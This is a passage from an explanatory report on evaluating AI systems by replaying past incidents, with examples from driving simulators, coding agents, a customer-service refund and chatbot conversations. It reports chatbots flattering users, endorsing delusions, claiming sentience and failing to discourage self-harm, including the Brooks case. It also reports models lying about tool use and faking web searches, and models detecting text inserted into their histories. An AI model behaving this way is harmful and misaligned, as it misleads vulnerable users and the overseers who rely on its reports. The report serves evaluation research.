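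Paraphrasing can make inserted text easier for the candidate to detect. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, Opus 4.5 wrote the inserted text itself, on instruction. When other models reworded that text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose by a factor of about 4.7. Imitating the candidate's style worked much better. When the researchers gave Opus 4.5 five of its normal answers to imitate while writing the insertions, its detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Its tendency to return to its usual preference fell by less, so disguising the words does not make the candidate behave as though it had chosen them. Rewriting also alters the evidence. If the source system wrote "I found two matching orders" and the paraphrase says "I found your order", the candidate loses the warning that should have made it stop.

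If the replay starts before the source system's first error, the candidate doesn't inherit a mistake that it might defend. In the kettle case, the evaluator could start from the customer's first message, so the candidate would inherit none of the agent's words or actions. In a longer incident, the candidate would still inherit some harmless replies. People may also disagree about which step was the first error. Searching by name alone might count as one, since it led to the ambiguous list.

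If the replay starts early, the candidate may never reach the dangerous moment. If it asks for an order number immediately, the evaluator learns that it would have avoided this incident, but not what it would do with two matching orders. Starting the replay at several points can show both. A candidate that acts safely from the beginning but refunds order 1042 when it inherits the search depends on its own earlier steps to stay safe, and might still fail after taking over from a less careful agent.

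### Checking the adapter on known cases

None of these remedies can correct a faulty adapter, so evaluators should first test the adapter on cases where they know the right answer. *Cam2Sim* (2026), which rebuilds recorded drives in CARLA, has a mode that sends the simulated car along the original path, so that an evaluator can compare the generated images with the real ones from the same viewpoints. A second mode then lets the driving software steer. If the images already differ badly on the original path, evaluators have little reason to trust what the software does on a new one.

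For an agent, the evaluator could run the candidate on two cases, first with its own tools and then through the adapter. In the first case, the shop has only one J. Marsh and one damaged kettle, and the right action is to refund it. In the second, a customer openly asks for a refund on somebody else's order, and the right action is to refuse. Suppose the candidate makes 98 of 100 correct refunds with its own tools but only 70 through the adapter. The adapter is then blocking refunds, and a low rate of wrong refunds in the incident replay may only mean that the candidate has trouble refunding anything. If the candidate refuses the improper request with its own tools but grants it through the adapter, the adapter has probably removed a safeguard.

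The known cases also need to be as long as the incident. An adapter that works on a five-message complaint may fail after 200 messages, when it has to shorten the history.

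## What happens when the new system acts differently?

Even with a perfect adapter, divergence would remain a second obstacle. A recording matches the candidate's situation only while the candidate repeats the recorded actions. In the kettle case, it stops matching as soon as the candidate looks up the customer's identity instead of issuing the refund.

A simple model shows how soon this happens in a longer incident. If the candidate has the same chance q of departing from the recording at every step, the log still applies after k steps with probability

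P(k) = (1 − q)ᵏ

If the candidate has a 20% chance of choosing a different action at each step (q = 20%), it soon ends up in a different situation from the recorded system. The log still applies after five steps in 0.8⁵ = 33% of runs, and after ten steps in 0.8¹⁰ = 11%. On average, the candidate repeats (1 − q)/q = 4 recorded actions before choosing a different one, which is 8% of a 50-step recording.

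Real departures are less regular than this. Two systems may act the same way on every routine step and differ only on the difficult ones. Some departures also make no difference. A search for "Marsh" instead of "J. Marsh" might return the same two orders, and the rest of the log would still apply. Evaluators therefore have to measure how much of a recording remains usable, and researchers have done so for cars and for coding agents.

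### Recorded traffic cannot react

Self-driving car researchers replay recorded traffic around a simulated car. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) proposed three tests for software that plans a car's path, based on 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities. In the open-loop test, the software proposes a path at each moment, but the car stays on its recorded course. In the non-reactive closed-loop test, the software steers the car while every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements. In the reactive closed-loop test, the software steers and the other vehicles respond to the car.

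In the non-reactive test, the software can change its own position but not how anyone else behaves. Suppose that in the recording a second car follows 15 m behind the first, both at 10 m/s. The candidate takes over the first car and drives at 8 m/s. The replayed follower keeps to 10 m/s and hits it after 7.5 seconds, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

Reactive simulators often use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how a driver follows the vehicle in front. When the gap is closing, the follower's acceleration is

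a = a_max [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/g)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max b))

Here v is the follower's speed, v₀ its desired speed, g the gap, Δv the closing speed and s* the desired gap. With typical settings (a minimum gap s₀ of 2.5 m, a time gap T of 1.2 seconds, a maximum acceleration a_max of 2 m/s² and comfortable braking b of 3 m/s²), the desired gap in the example is 18.6 m. The actual gap is only 15 m, so the follower brakes at about 3 m/s².

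These settings come from *AETHER*, a November 2026 study that measured how much the replayed traffic matters. *AETHER* ran four driving programs through 55 scenes rebuilt from recordings. Each program started every scene three times, once from the recorded position and twice from slightly shifted ones, and drove for up to 12 seconds. The study then repeated each run from the same start with reactive traffic. A reactive vehicle followed its recorded path and speed until something blocked it. It then braked according to the IDM and later caught up with its recorded timetable.

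With replayed traffic, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, and most of the collisions were not the software's fault. A collision counted as the software's fault unless its car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Of the collisions that were not its fault, 98% were rear-end, and only 6% followed hard braking by the software. In 656 paired episodes, reactive traffic cut the number with a collision that was not the software's fault from 195 to 9. The number with a collision that was its fault rose from 113 to 139, a change small enough to be due to chance.

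Replayed traffic badly inflated the collision rate but did not visibly change the ranking of the four programs, although neighbouring programs scored too close together to separate with confidence. Replay may therefore be good enough for choosing between products, but not for deciding whether a candidate would have avoided a particular crash, because the answer may depend on a replayed vehicle that could not brake.

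The choice of reactive traffic also affects the results. When the researchers reran two of the programs under identical conditions, 5 to 6% of the episodes changed from a collision to no collision or the reverse. When they replaced their traffic with three simple IDM cars, about half of the episodes changed. The second comparison also changed the number of vehicles, so it gives an upper limit on the effect of the vehicles' behaviour. The main comparison has a milder form of the same problem, because the reactive version adds cars where traffic thins out. The vehicles in that version never change lanes, and nobody has checked them against real drivers.

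Image quality drops away from the recorded path, so the researchers trusted a moment only if the car was within 2 or 3 m of that path, depending on the program, and within 10° of its recorded heading. They trusted 78% of all moments, but only 64% of the collisions that were the software's fault happened at those moments. In the other 36%, the software may have been reacting to a poor image.

### Testing the simulator with the original actions

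An evaluator can check a reactive simulator by sending the original driver's recorded path through it. A drive that was safe in reality should also be safe in the simulation, but in nuPlan's simulator it often isn't. *CaRL* (2025) reports that the recorded human drives scored 93.5 out of 100 with replayed traffic and only 80.3 with reactive IDM traffic. The human's path was the same in both cases, but the IDM vehicles didn't make room for it as the real ones had.

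Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM vehicles near the tested car with vehicles controlled by a model trained on recorded driving. In their tests, the human drives scored 75.86 with IDM traffic and 94.25 with the trained model. They explain that IDM vehicles respond only to the vehicle directly ahead and can be uncooperative at junctions. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's designers left pedestrians and cyclists non-reactive because their behaviour is hard to model.

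This check is a form of same-system control, and it also works for software agents. Before testing any candidate in an imitation shop, the evaluator can replay the source system's recorded search and refund there. The imitation should return two orders and then send £90 to the wrong J. Marsh, as in the original incident. If it rejects the refund instead, it would also block the same mistake by a careless candidate.

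An unrealistic simulator can distort comparisons between planners as well as their scores. In the *CaRL* tests, a planner trained to imitate human drivers scored 90 with replayed traffic and 83 with IDM traffic, while the researchers' own planner scored 91.3 and 90.6. The imitator had learned from recordings in which the other vehicles behaved like people, so the IDM's odd behaviour may explain some of its drop. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which switching from IDM traffic to trained vehicles changed the ranking of planners.

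Their own experiment shows that scoring can also mislead. They compared their planner with recorded human drives in 150 scenes. On 16 safety and traffic rules that make no reference to the recording, the planner did as well as the humans on average, differing by 0.04 percentage points. On two rules that measure closeness to the recorded path, it did 10.1 points worse. The average hides some real weaknesses, such as 2.3 points less compliance with speed limits, but most of the apparent deficit was a penalty for driving differently. An evaluator would make the same mistake in the kettle case by marking the identity lookup as an error because the source system hadn't done one.

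### When does a short open-loop test work?

Closed-loop simulation is slow and takes a lot of computing power, so researchers have looked for open-loop tests that predict its results. In *NAVSIM* (2024), the software receives one set of real sensor data and plans a path for the next four seconds. The simulated car follows this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score depends on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, rather than distance from the human driver's path.

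To check the method, the researchers compared 151 planners on 396 scenes. The NAVSIM score matched closed-loop results better than a score based on the human's path. The match improved when they shortened the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to four, which left less time for small errors to build up. Most of these closed-loop runs also used replayed traffic. Switching to IDM traffic made little difference to the match, but the *CaRL* results give reason to doubt that IDM traffic is a demanding test of realism.

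*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a harder check, whether scores based on four seconds of driving predict performance over a whole route. It compares published results for eight driving programs on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with reactive traffic on 220 short routes. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Only three of the 28 possible pairs of programs ranked in opposite order on the two tests. Plain distance from the recorded path, available for seven programs, had no significant relationship with the closed-loop scores.

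The clearest reversal involved a program called SafeDrive. It had the best collision-avoidance score of the eight in the short test and came third overall, but it fell to fifth on the full routes. The researchers attribute the drop to its caution, which lost it points for driving too slowly. They also describe a "snowball effect" that could explain such reversals. A car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses almost nothing, but over a whole route the same habit can make it miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. The short test can also overrate aggressive driving, because replayed vehicles never brake or swerve in response to a car that cuts in front of them.

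Eight programs are a small sample, and rerunning the same program on Bench2Drive can change its score by about five points. Wang and colleagues also cite Waymo research in which open-loop errors and closed-loop failures rose and fell together consistently for programs of a single design. This relationship did not hold across different designs, which is discouraging for cross-system replay because it usually compares systems of different designs. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, recommend backing any strong claim with at least one test on real recordings and one in a reactive simulation.

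Evaluators replaying an incident should keep the open-loop part short and score the harm directly. A frozen-prefix replay does both, since the candidate gives only one response. The replay becomes unreliable when the evaluator keeps feeding the candidate recorded observations after the candidate has chosen a different action from the recorded one.

### Switching models during a coding task

Software agents can diverge from a recording more abruptly than cars can. A car that brakes slightly early is still close to its recorded position, but an agent that issues a different command can get back completely different text. Gonuguntla's *The Replay Gap* (August 2026) measured how much this matters, using the branching replays described earlier.

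Gonuguntla used two models from the same family, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-14B, on software-repair tasks with a limit of 50 steps. One model first worked on a task until it finished or ran out of steps. She then rebuilt the container as it was 30% and 70% of the way through that run, and from each point ran one branch with the other model and one control. About 900 runs produced 717 branches for comparison.

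The table gives the share of the original run's remaining actions that a branch repeated before its first departure. An evaluator who relied on the old log would be working with the right situation only for this share of the steps:

| Switch | Branching point | After the switch | Control with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model to large | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small model to large | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
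| Large model to small | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large model to small | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

When the switch came early, the new model usually departed from the recording at its first action. The large model did so in 74% of branches and the small one in 77%. In the early controls, the small model departed from its own recorded first action 35% of the time, and the large one only 6%. Despite the similar departure rates after a switch, the switch itself therefore added 39 percentage points when the large model replaced the small one and 71 when the small model replaced the large one.

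Switching to the new model later in the log caused less divergence, probably because more of the work was already finished. This is mildly encouraging for incident replay, since evaluators often start just before the harm. But even after a late switch, more than 60% of the remaining log described a situation that the new model never reached.

Gonuguntla compared the exact text of commands, so listing the same files with one extra option would count as a departure. The figures therefore overstate how often the surroundings changed. Task results better indicate whether the departures mattered. In five branches, switching models changed whether the agent completed the task. Three switches to the large model turned failure into success, and two switches to the small model did the reverse. The result did not change in any of the 359 controls.

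She then tested a method that needs no new runs. It predicts the result of a switch from how the new model did when it worked on the same task from the beginning. The predictions were right 97 to 100% of the time, but mostly because nearly every run failed. Only five cases involved a real or predicted success, and the method got all five wrong. It missed all three of the large model's rescues, two of which were on the same task, and predicted two successes that never happened. Predicting failure every time would have been right in two of the five cases.

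Five decisive cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The study also used a single scaffolding, 30 tasks per set of runs and two small models that, working alone, completed between 0 and 3% of the tasks. Gonuguntla herself says the study shows that the inputs to log-based evaluation are wrong, not that the method would rank capable agents incorrectly. More capable models might stay closer to each other's recordings if there are only a few good ways to repair a program, but finding out would require repeating the experiment with them.

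### Reruns at temperature 0

Both models ran at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the highest-scoring token. In theory, the same input then always produces the same output, so the controls should have matched the original runs exactly. About half of the large model's controls did, but the small model's output differed from its own recording in 96% of the early controls and 90% of the late ones.

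The likely explanation is how the computer ran the models. Both were compressed to store numbers with less precision, the small model in a format called FP8 and the large one in a format called AWQ. A server also processes several requests at once, and the mix of requests can change how it rounds intermediate results. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. The model then writes a different command, receives a different reply and continues from there. Because the two models differed in size as well as format, the study can't show how much the format contributed.

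Evaluators therefore still need a same-system control when they set the temperature to 0. Suppose a candidate departs from the recorded first action in 40% of runs. If the source system departs from its own recording in 35%, the two systems may hardly differ. If the model runs on another company's servers, the evaluator may not know which number format the company uses, or whether the format has changed since the incident.

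### Reweighting old records

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a way to estimate how one policy would perform from records of another, without running the new one. *Importance weighting* counts each record more or less heavily, depending on how likely the candidate was to take the same actions. With A for the source system's policy and B for the candidate's, the weight of a record is

w = ∏ₜ B(aₜ | hₜ) / A(aₜ | hₜ)

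The environment's own probabilities cancel out, because it responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. If yᵢ is 1 when record i ended in harm and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate of harm for the candidate over n records is

r(B) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ

This works well for a single decision. Suppose the shop has 100 records of its agent facing the same two orders, and the agent refunded order 1042 in 60 of them. The candidate would refund that order 5% of the time. Each of the 60 harmful records then has a weight of 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth. Their weights add up to 5, and dividing by 100 gives the correct rate of 5%.

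The weights multiply at each step, so over a long run they become useless. If B gives each logged action a probability of 0.5 where A gave it 0.9, the weight after 50 steps is (0.5/0.9)⁵⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³, and the record contributes practically nothing to the estimate. The estimate then depends on the rare records in which A happened to act as B would, which have enormous weights.

Statisticians measure the loss with the *effective sample size*:

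n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

Suppose there are two options at each step, and A takes the first 90% of the time while B is equally likely to take either. Each step then divides the effective sample size by about 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 = 2.8. Getting as much information as one run of B provides takes roughly 165 records of A after five steps and about 10²² after 50 steps.

One way to reduce the problem is to multiply only the ratios up to the moment of harm, since later actions can't affect whether it occurred. This would help in the kettle case, where the harm came at the second action. Another way is to combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, which makes the estimate steadier but adds any bias in the model.

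Neither method helps if the source system never took the action. If the shop's agent has never looked up a customer's identity, no record shows what happens after it does, and weighting the records can't supply that information. Gonuguntla points out that this is normal for language models. Their actions are free text, so the source system gives almost no probability to most of the exact actions the new system would take. She suggests checking any such estimate with branching replays.

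The formula also needs a fair sample of the source system's runs, including the harmless ones, but people usually put a run in an incident file because it went wrong.

### When the recording has no answer

An evaluator who wants to continue after the first departure has to find replies that the recording doesn't contain. There are four main ways to deal with the candidate's identity lookup:

| Remedy | What the candidate receives | Main weakness |
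|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first departure | Nothing, because the run ends | The outcome remains unknown |
| Reuse recorded answers | A stored reply or an error | The reply may be out of date or answer a different question |
| Simulate the answer | A reply written by a language model | The model may invent the fact that decides the outcome |
| Rebuild the environment | A reply from the real tool, working on a saved copy of the database | Somebody must have saved the copy, and the tool may still affect the outside world |

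Stopping the run avoids giving the candidate false information, but the evaluator must not count stopped runs as either safe or harmful. Suppose that out of 100 runs, the candidate refunds the wrong order (1042) in 5, refunds the right order (1041) in 65, and looks up the customer's identity in 30, which are stopped. Its true rate of wrong refunds is between 5% and 35%. Leaving out the stopped runs would give 5 out of 70, or 7%, but this assumes that the candidate would make wrong refunds just as often after checking the customer's identity. The range is widest for candidates that behave least like the source system, and these are often the ones an evaluator most wants to test.

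Recorded answers work for facts that stay the same, so mock replay can use them to compare how two models interpret an old investigation. They fail once the candidate changes something. Suppose the candidate correctly refunds order 1041, then repeats the search to check that the refund went through. The stored search result dates from before the refund, so the order still appears unrefunded, and the candidate may refund it again. The evaluator would then record a second refund that the replay caused, just as a replayed car causes a collision by failing to brake.

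A simulated answer can take the candidate's earlier actions into account, and OpenAI has built a tool simulator for its own replays. In the kettle case, however, the simulator has to pick which J. Marsh is in the chat. If its answer points to order 1041, the candidate will probably make the right refund, but if it points to order 1042, the candidate may send £90 to the wrong person on apparently good evidence. The evaluator can test the simulator by hiding a recorded reply, such as the list of two orders, and checking whether the simulator produces an equivalent one. It also helps to mark every simulated reply, as *AETHER* did with untrustworthy moments, and to report how many harmful outcomes followed one.

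Rebuilding the environment gives the strongest evidence. Gonuguntla's rebuilt containers reproduced almost every recorded return code, although comparing return codes would miss a command that succeeded but produced different output from the original. Her tasks suit the method unusually well because everything the agent could change was inside the container.

Rebuilding outside a container can be dangerous, because the evaluator may have to rerun every recorded action before the branching point, including any that affected real people. Suppose the branch begins just after the refund, to test whether the candidate would notice the mistake, and the refund tool is still connected to the bank. Each rebuild then sends another £90 to the wrong J. Marsh, so a hundred runs of the candidate and a hundred controls would cost the shop £18,000. The candidate might also do something new, such as emailing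 both customers and revealing one person's order to the other.

Restoring a saved copy of the database is safer than repeating the actions that produced its contents. The evaluator also has to replace every tool that reaches the outside world with an imitation that updates the copy and returns the usual confirmation instead of an error. If nobody saved a copy, the evaluator may have to use an incident reconstruction.

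Evaluators can combine these remedies by using the recorded replies while the candidate repeats the recorded actions, the saved copy once the candidate does something different, and a simulator only for responses the copy can't provide. The reactive vehicles in the *AETHER* study similarly keep to their recorded course until the tested car gets in the way. The saved copy restores the orders and payments but not the customer, so if the candidate asks for an order number, a person or another model has to write J. Marsh's reply. A chatbot without tools can change nothing in its surroundings except the user's replies.

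## What have replays of chatbot conversations found?

A conversation with a chatbot that has no tools is the simplest kind of incident to replay because the evaluator needs only the messages. If the candidate writes a single reply, the evaluator doesn't have to invent the user's response to it. Some published replays use conversations that went badly, and others use ordinary conversations picked at random.

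### The Brooks conversation

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in 2025. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. The delusion lasted about three weeks.

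In August 2025, the New York Times tested whether other chatbots would have done the same. For *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash parts of the conversation to continue. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they took over. At the point where Brooks had written that he was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day, both models encouraged him to eat, as ChatGPT had, but also confirmed his breakthroughs.

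Yet Gemini had helped Brooks escape the delusion. When he described his discovery to it in a separate conversation, it told him the chance that the discovery was real was close to zero. Hill and Freedman attribute the different answer to the fresh start. Gemini had the whole fantastic story by the third message of that conversation, whereas in the newspaper's test it received a story that had developed step by step, along with ChatGPT's earlier endorsements.

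Neither result shows whether Gemini would have led Brooks into the delusion, because the test began after ChatGPT had already done much of the damage, and the fresh conversation skipped the gradual build-up. The test does show that the failure was not unique to ChatGPT, since two competitors continued the same story. But the newspaper reported examples rather than failure rates, and one man's conversation is not enough to rank three chatbots.

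### How *DelusionEval* works

*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, applies the same idea to many more conversations. Its test conversations come from 18 people, whose chats the researchers selected from a collection of 391,562 messages. GPT-4o wrote 89.5% of the chatbot messages in that collection, and GPT-5 wrote the rest.

The researchers looked for 16 behaviours in five categories. Four categories are harmful: sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), delusional behaviour (including endorsing a user's delusion and claiming to be sentient), inappropriate closeness to the user, and helping with violence or self-harm. The fifth category, discouraging violence or self-harm, is desirable.

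Software divided the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages and picked out those in which a behaviour was especially common. Eight researchers then checked these by hand and kept 589 different stretches. Some are used to test more than one behaviour, so there are 677 tests, with 12,591 messages in total.

Each test is a series of frozen-prefix replays, one for each user message in a stretch of conversation. The candidate first answers the opening message alone. It then receives the opening message, the original chatbot's reply and the second user message, and so on.

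Another model, GPT-5.1, judges how clearly each reply shows the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10. A cutoff of 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behaviour, turns this into a yes or no. If s(a, h, u) is 1 when the reply to user message u in history h shows behaviour a, and 0 otherwise, the candidate's score is

S(a) = Σₕ Σᵤ s(a, h, u) / Σₕ U(h)

where U(h) is the number of replies scored in history h. For example, a candidate that endorses a delusion in 3 of 10 replies in one history and in 1 of 6 in another scores 4/16, or 25%.

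The paper's main text puts the judge's accuracy at 77.9%, compared with labels that people had agreed on by majority. Its appendix gives that figure for a Gemini judge and 79.8% for GPT-5.1, the one that scored the replies. A judge can get many labels right by chance when one answer is common, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

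GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.509, which implies that chance would have produced about 59% agreement. The judge's agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. An individual verdict is unreliable, but a large difference between two candidates is unlikely to come from random judging errors alone. Since the judge is an OpenAI model and OpenAI's newest models did well, scoring the replies again with another company's judge would be a useful check.

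### Which chatbots did better?

The researchers tested 16 models, the newest of which date from spring 2026. These are some of the results, as percentages of replies:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
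| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

A chatbot can score low for delusional behaviour without being safe. One that changes the subject, for example, would rarely endorse delusions but would also rarely discourage self-harm. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had a similar record. It rarely endorsed delusions but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of its replies, far less often than the original chatbots.

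Newer and larger models were not consistently better. Delusional behaviour rose from 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 64.1%, did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 56.0%. Having GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering reduced delusional behaviour by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In its reasoning traces, a large Qwen model often justified its replies by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing, which may be why more reasoning might not help.

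### Rerunning GPT-4o

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, so running it again provides an approximate same-system control. It did much better the second time:

| Category | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Inappropriate closeness | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helps with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

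Without the GPT-4o rerun, GPT-5.4 would appear to have reduced delusional behaviour by 70.6 points. Compared with GPT-4o under the same conditions, the reduction was 34.7 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6), so about half of the apparent improvement was not specific to GPT-5.4.

Rerunning GPT-4o also changes how some models compare with it. All 16 models had lower rates of delusional behaviour than the original transcripts. But Grok 4.20 showed it in 70.0% of replies, about 20 points more than GPT-4o in the rerun, and both Gemini 2.5 models also did worse than GPT-4o. Comparing models only with the transcripts could therefore lead a user to switch from GPT-4o to a chatbot that did worse in the same test.

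According to the *DelusionEval* project's summary, a drop was to be expected because the researchers had selected conversations in which the harmful behaviour occurred. They also suggest that the replay left out parts of the original product, such as system prompts, earlier messages and memory of other conversations, or used a different version of the model. The rerun used a version dated November 2024, before the April 2025 update that made the model excessively flattering. Not all of the original replies came from GPT-4o, which wrote 64% of those in the selected histories. The source of another 26% is unknown.

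Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes. The researchers conclude that their test may underestimate delusional behaviour in real products, which would be true if the parts missing from the test made the original chatbot behave worse. But leaving parts out can also make a model behave worse. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the chat product, although that audit also left out memory. The comparison between candidates is more reliable than any estimate of how they would behave as products, because they all lacked the same parts of the original setting.

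### The effect of a longer conversation

To see whether 20 messages were enough, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

One possible explanation is that a longer history contains more bad replies for the candidate to imitate. The researchers tested this with a regression that estimates the effect of length separately from the effect of earlier bad behaviour:

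y = α + β₁(N/100) + β₂(p/0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour, N is the number of extra messages, and p is the share of earlier chatbot replies that show the same behaviour. After allowing for p, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and the rate of inappropriate closeness by about 6. Each extra 100 messages also lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

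Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave several models the history of one simulated conversation and coded 200 replies by hand. A longer delusional history worsened the behaviour of some models but prompted stronger safety responses from others. Evaluators therefore can't correct the results of a short replay by adding a fixed amount to every candidate's failure rate. They have to run the longer histories, which *DelusionEval* did only for GPT-5.4.

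The 18 participants each contributed between 3 and 99 of the selected stretches, so a few people could have dominated the results. The researchers repeated their main comparisons 18 times, leaving out a different person each time, and no difference changed direction. This makes the comparisons more credible for these conversations, but 18 people who reported harm can't represent all users. The researchers also warn that a good score does not show that a chatbot is clinically safe.

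### Recovering from an older model's mistakes

Anthropic uses similar replays to test whether its new models can recover when a conversation has already gone wrong. In December 2025, it reported results from three tests about suicide and self-harm. The first used single messages with a clear risk, the second used longer artificial conversations, and the third used real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. In the third test, the new model continued from an older Claude model's replies as if they were its own.

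| Appropriate responses | Single messages | Artificial conversations | Replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The three models look almost equally safe on single messages, but the replay shows a gap of 55 percentage points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Revealing such differences is the main advantage of using troubled conversations. Most models handle an obvious warning sign well, so easy cases are little help in choosing between them. Anthropic cautions that the replay does not measure how likely a model is to respond well from the start of a conversation, because the models continue conversations that an older Claude had sometimes handled badly.

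A second replay tested sycophancy and produced much lower scores. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. But Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. The company also says it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which some users found excessive. Scoring only disagreement would favour a chatbot that disagrees too much, so evaluators should include conversations in which the user is right.

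### Forecasts from ordinary conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the most thoroughly checked form of frozen-prefix replay. Unlike the tests above, it draws its conversations at random from ordinary use, so the share of bad replies in the sample can be used to forecast how common they will be after release. The company can then measure the real rate and compare it with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 unwanted behaviours. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or reinforcing delusions, and nine concern conduct, such as lying about tool use. A grading model checked the final reply in each conversation.

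The researchers made retrospective forecasts for the earlier models, but registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real rates. They filed the first version before release in March 2026 and revised it in April after improving the simulation, still without having seen those rates. The model was already in use by then, so the revised forecasts were not strictly made before release.

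To measure an error, the researchers divide the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. A forecast of 15 per 100,000 replies is wrong by a factor of 1.5 if the real rate is 10, and so is a forecast of 6.7. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across the forecasts. These examples for GPT-5.4 are all per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
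|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best. Lying about tools became about three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The method's worst result for this model is in the fourth row, which covers "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming no change would have been much closer.

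### Past failures as a forecasting tool

OpenAI also had a collection of prompts, which it calls "Challenging Prompts", that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Comparing forecasts based on these prompts with forecasts based on ordinary conversations shows which are better.

Williams and colleagues first tested whether each method could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common, using cases in which the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply, so the prompts predicted no change. Without these three cases, the simulation would score 9 of 10 and the prompts 7 of 10. Ten cases are too few to show how much better the simulation is.

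The prompts can also make a problem look solved when it isn't. For help with non-violent crimes, the share of unsafe replies to the Challenging Prompts fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

For the harder task of predicting exact rates, the researchers fitted a formula that converts Challenging Prompts scores into real rates, using data from earlier models. The simulation was more accurate than this formula for six of nine behaviours. After seeing the real rates, the researchers found an error in the formula's inputs, and correcting it weakened the simulation's advantage. They therefore do not treat this result as a confirmed prediction.

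The simulation failed to beat an even simpler method, which was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The registered comparison scored each forecast by

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of bad replies among N real ones. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. Common behaviours weigh heavily in this average, so the poor forecast for false facts largely cancelled out the good one for lying about tools.

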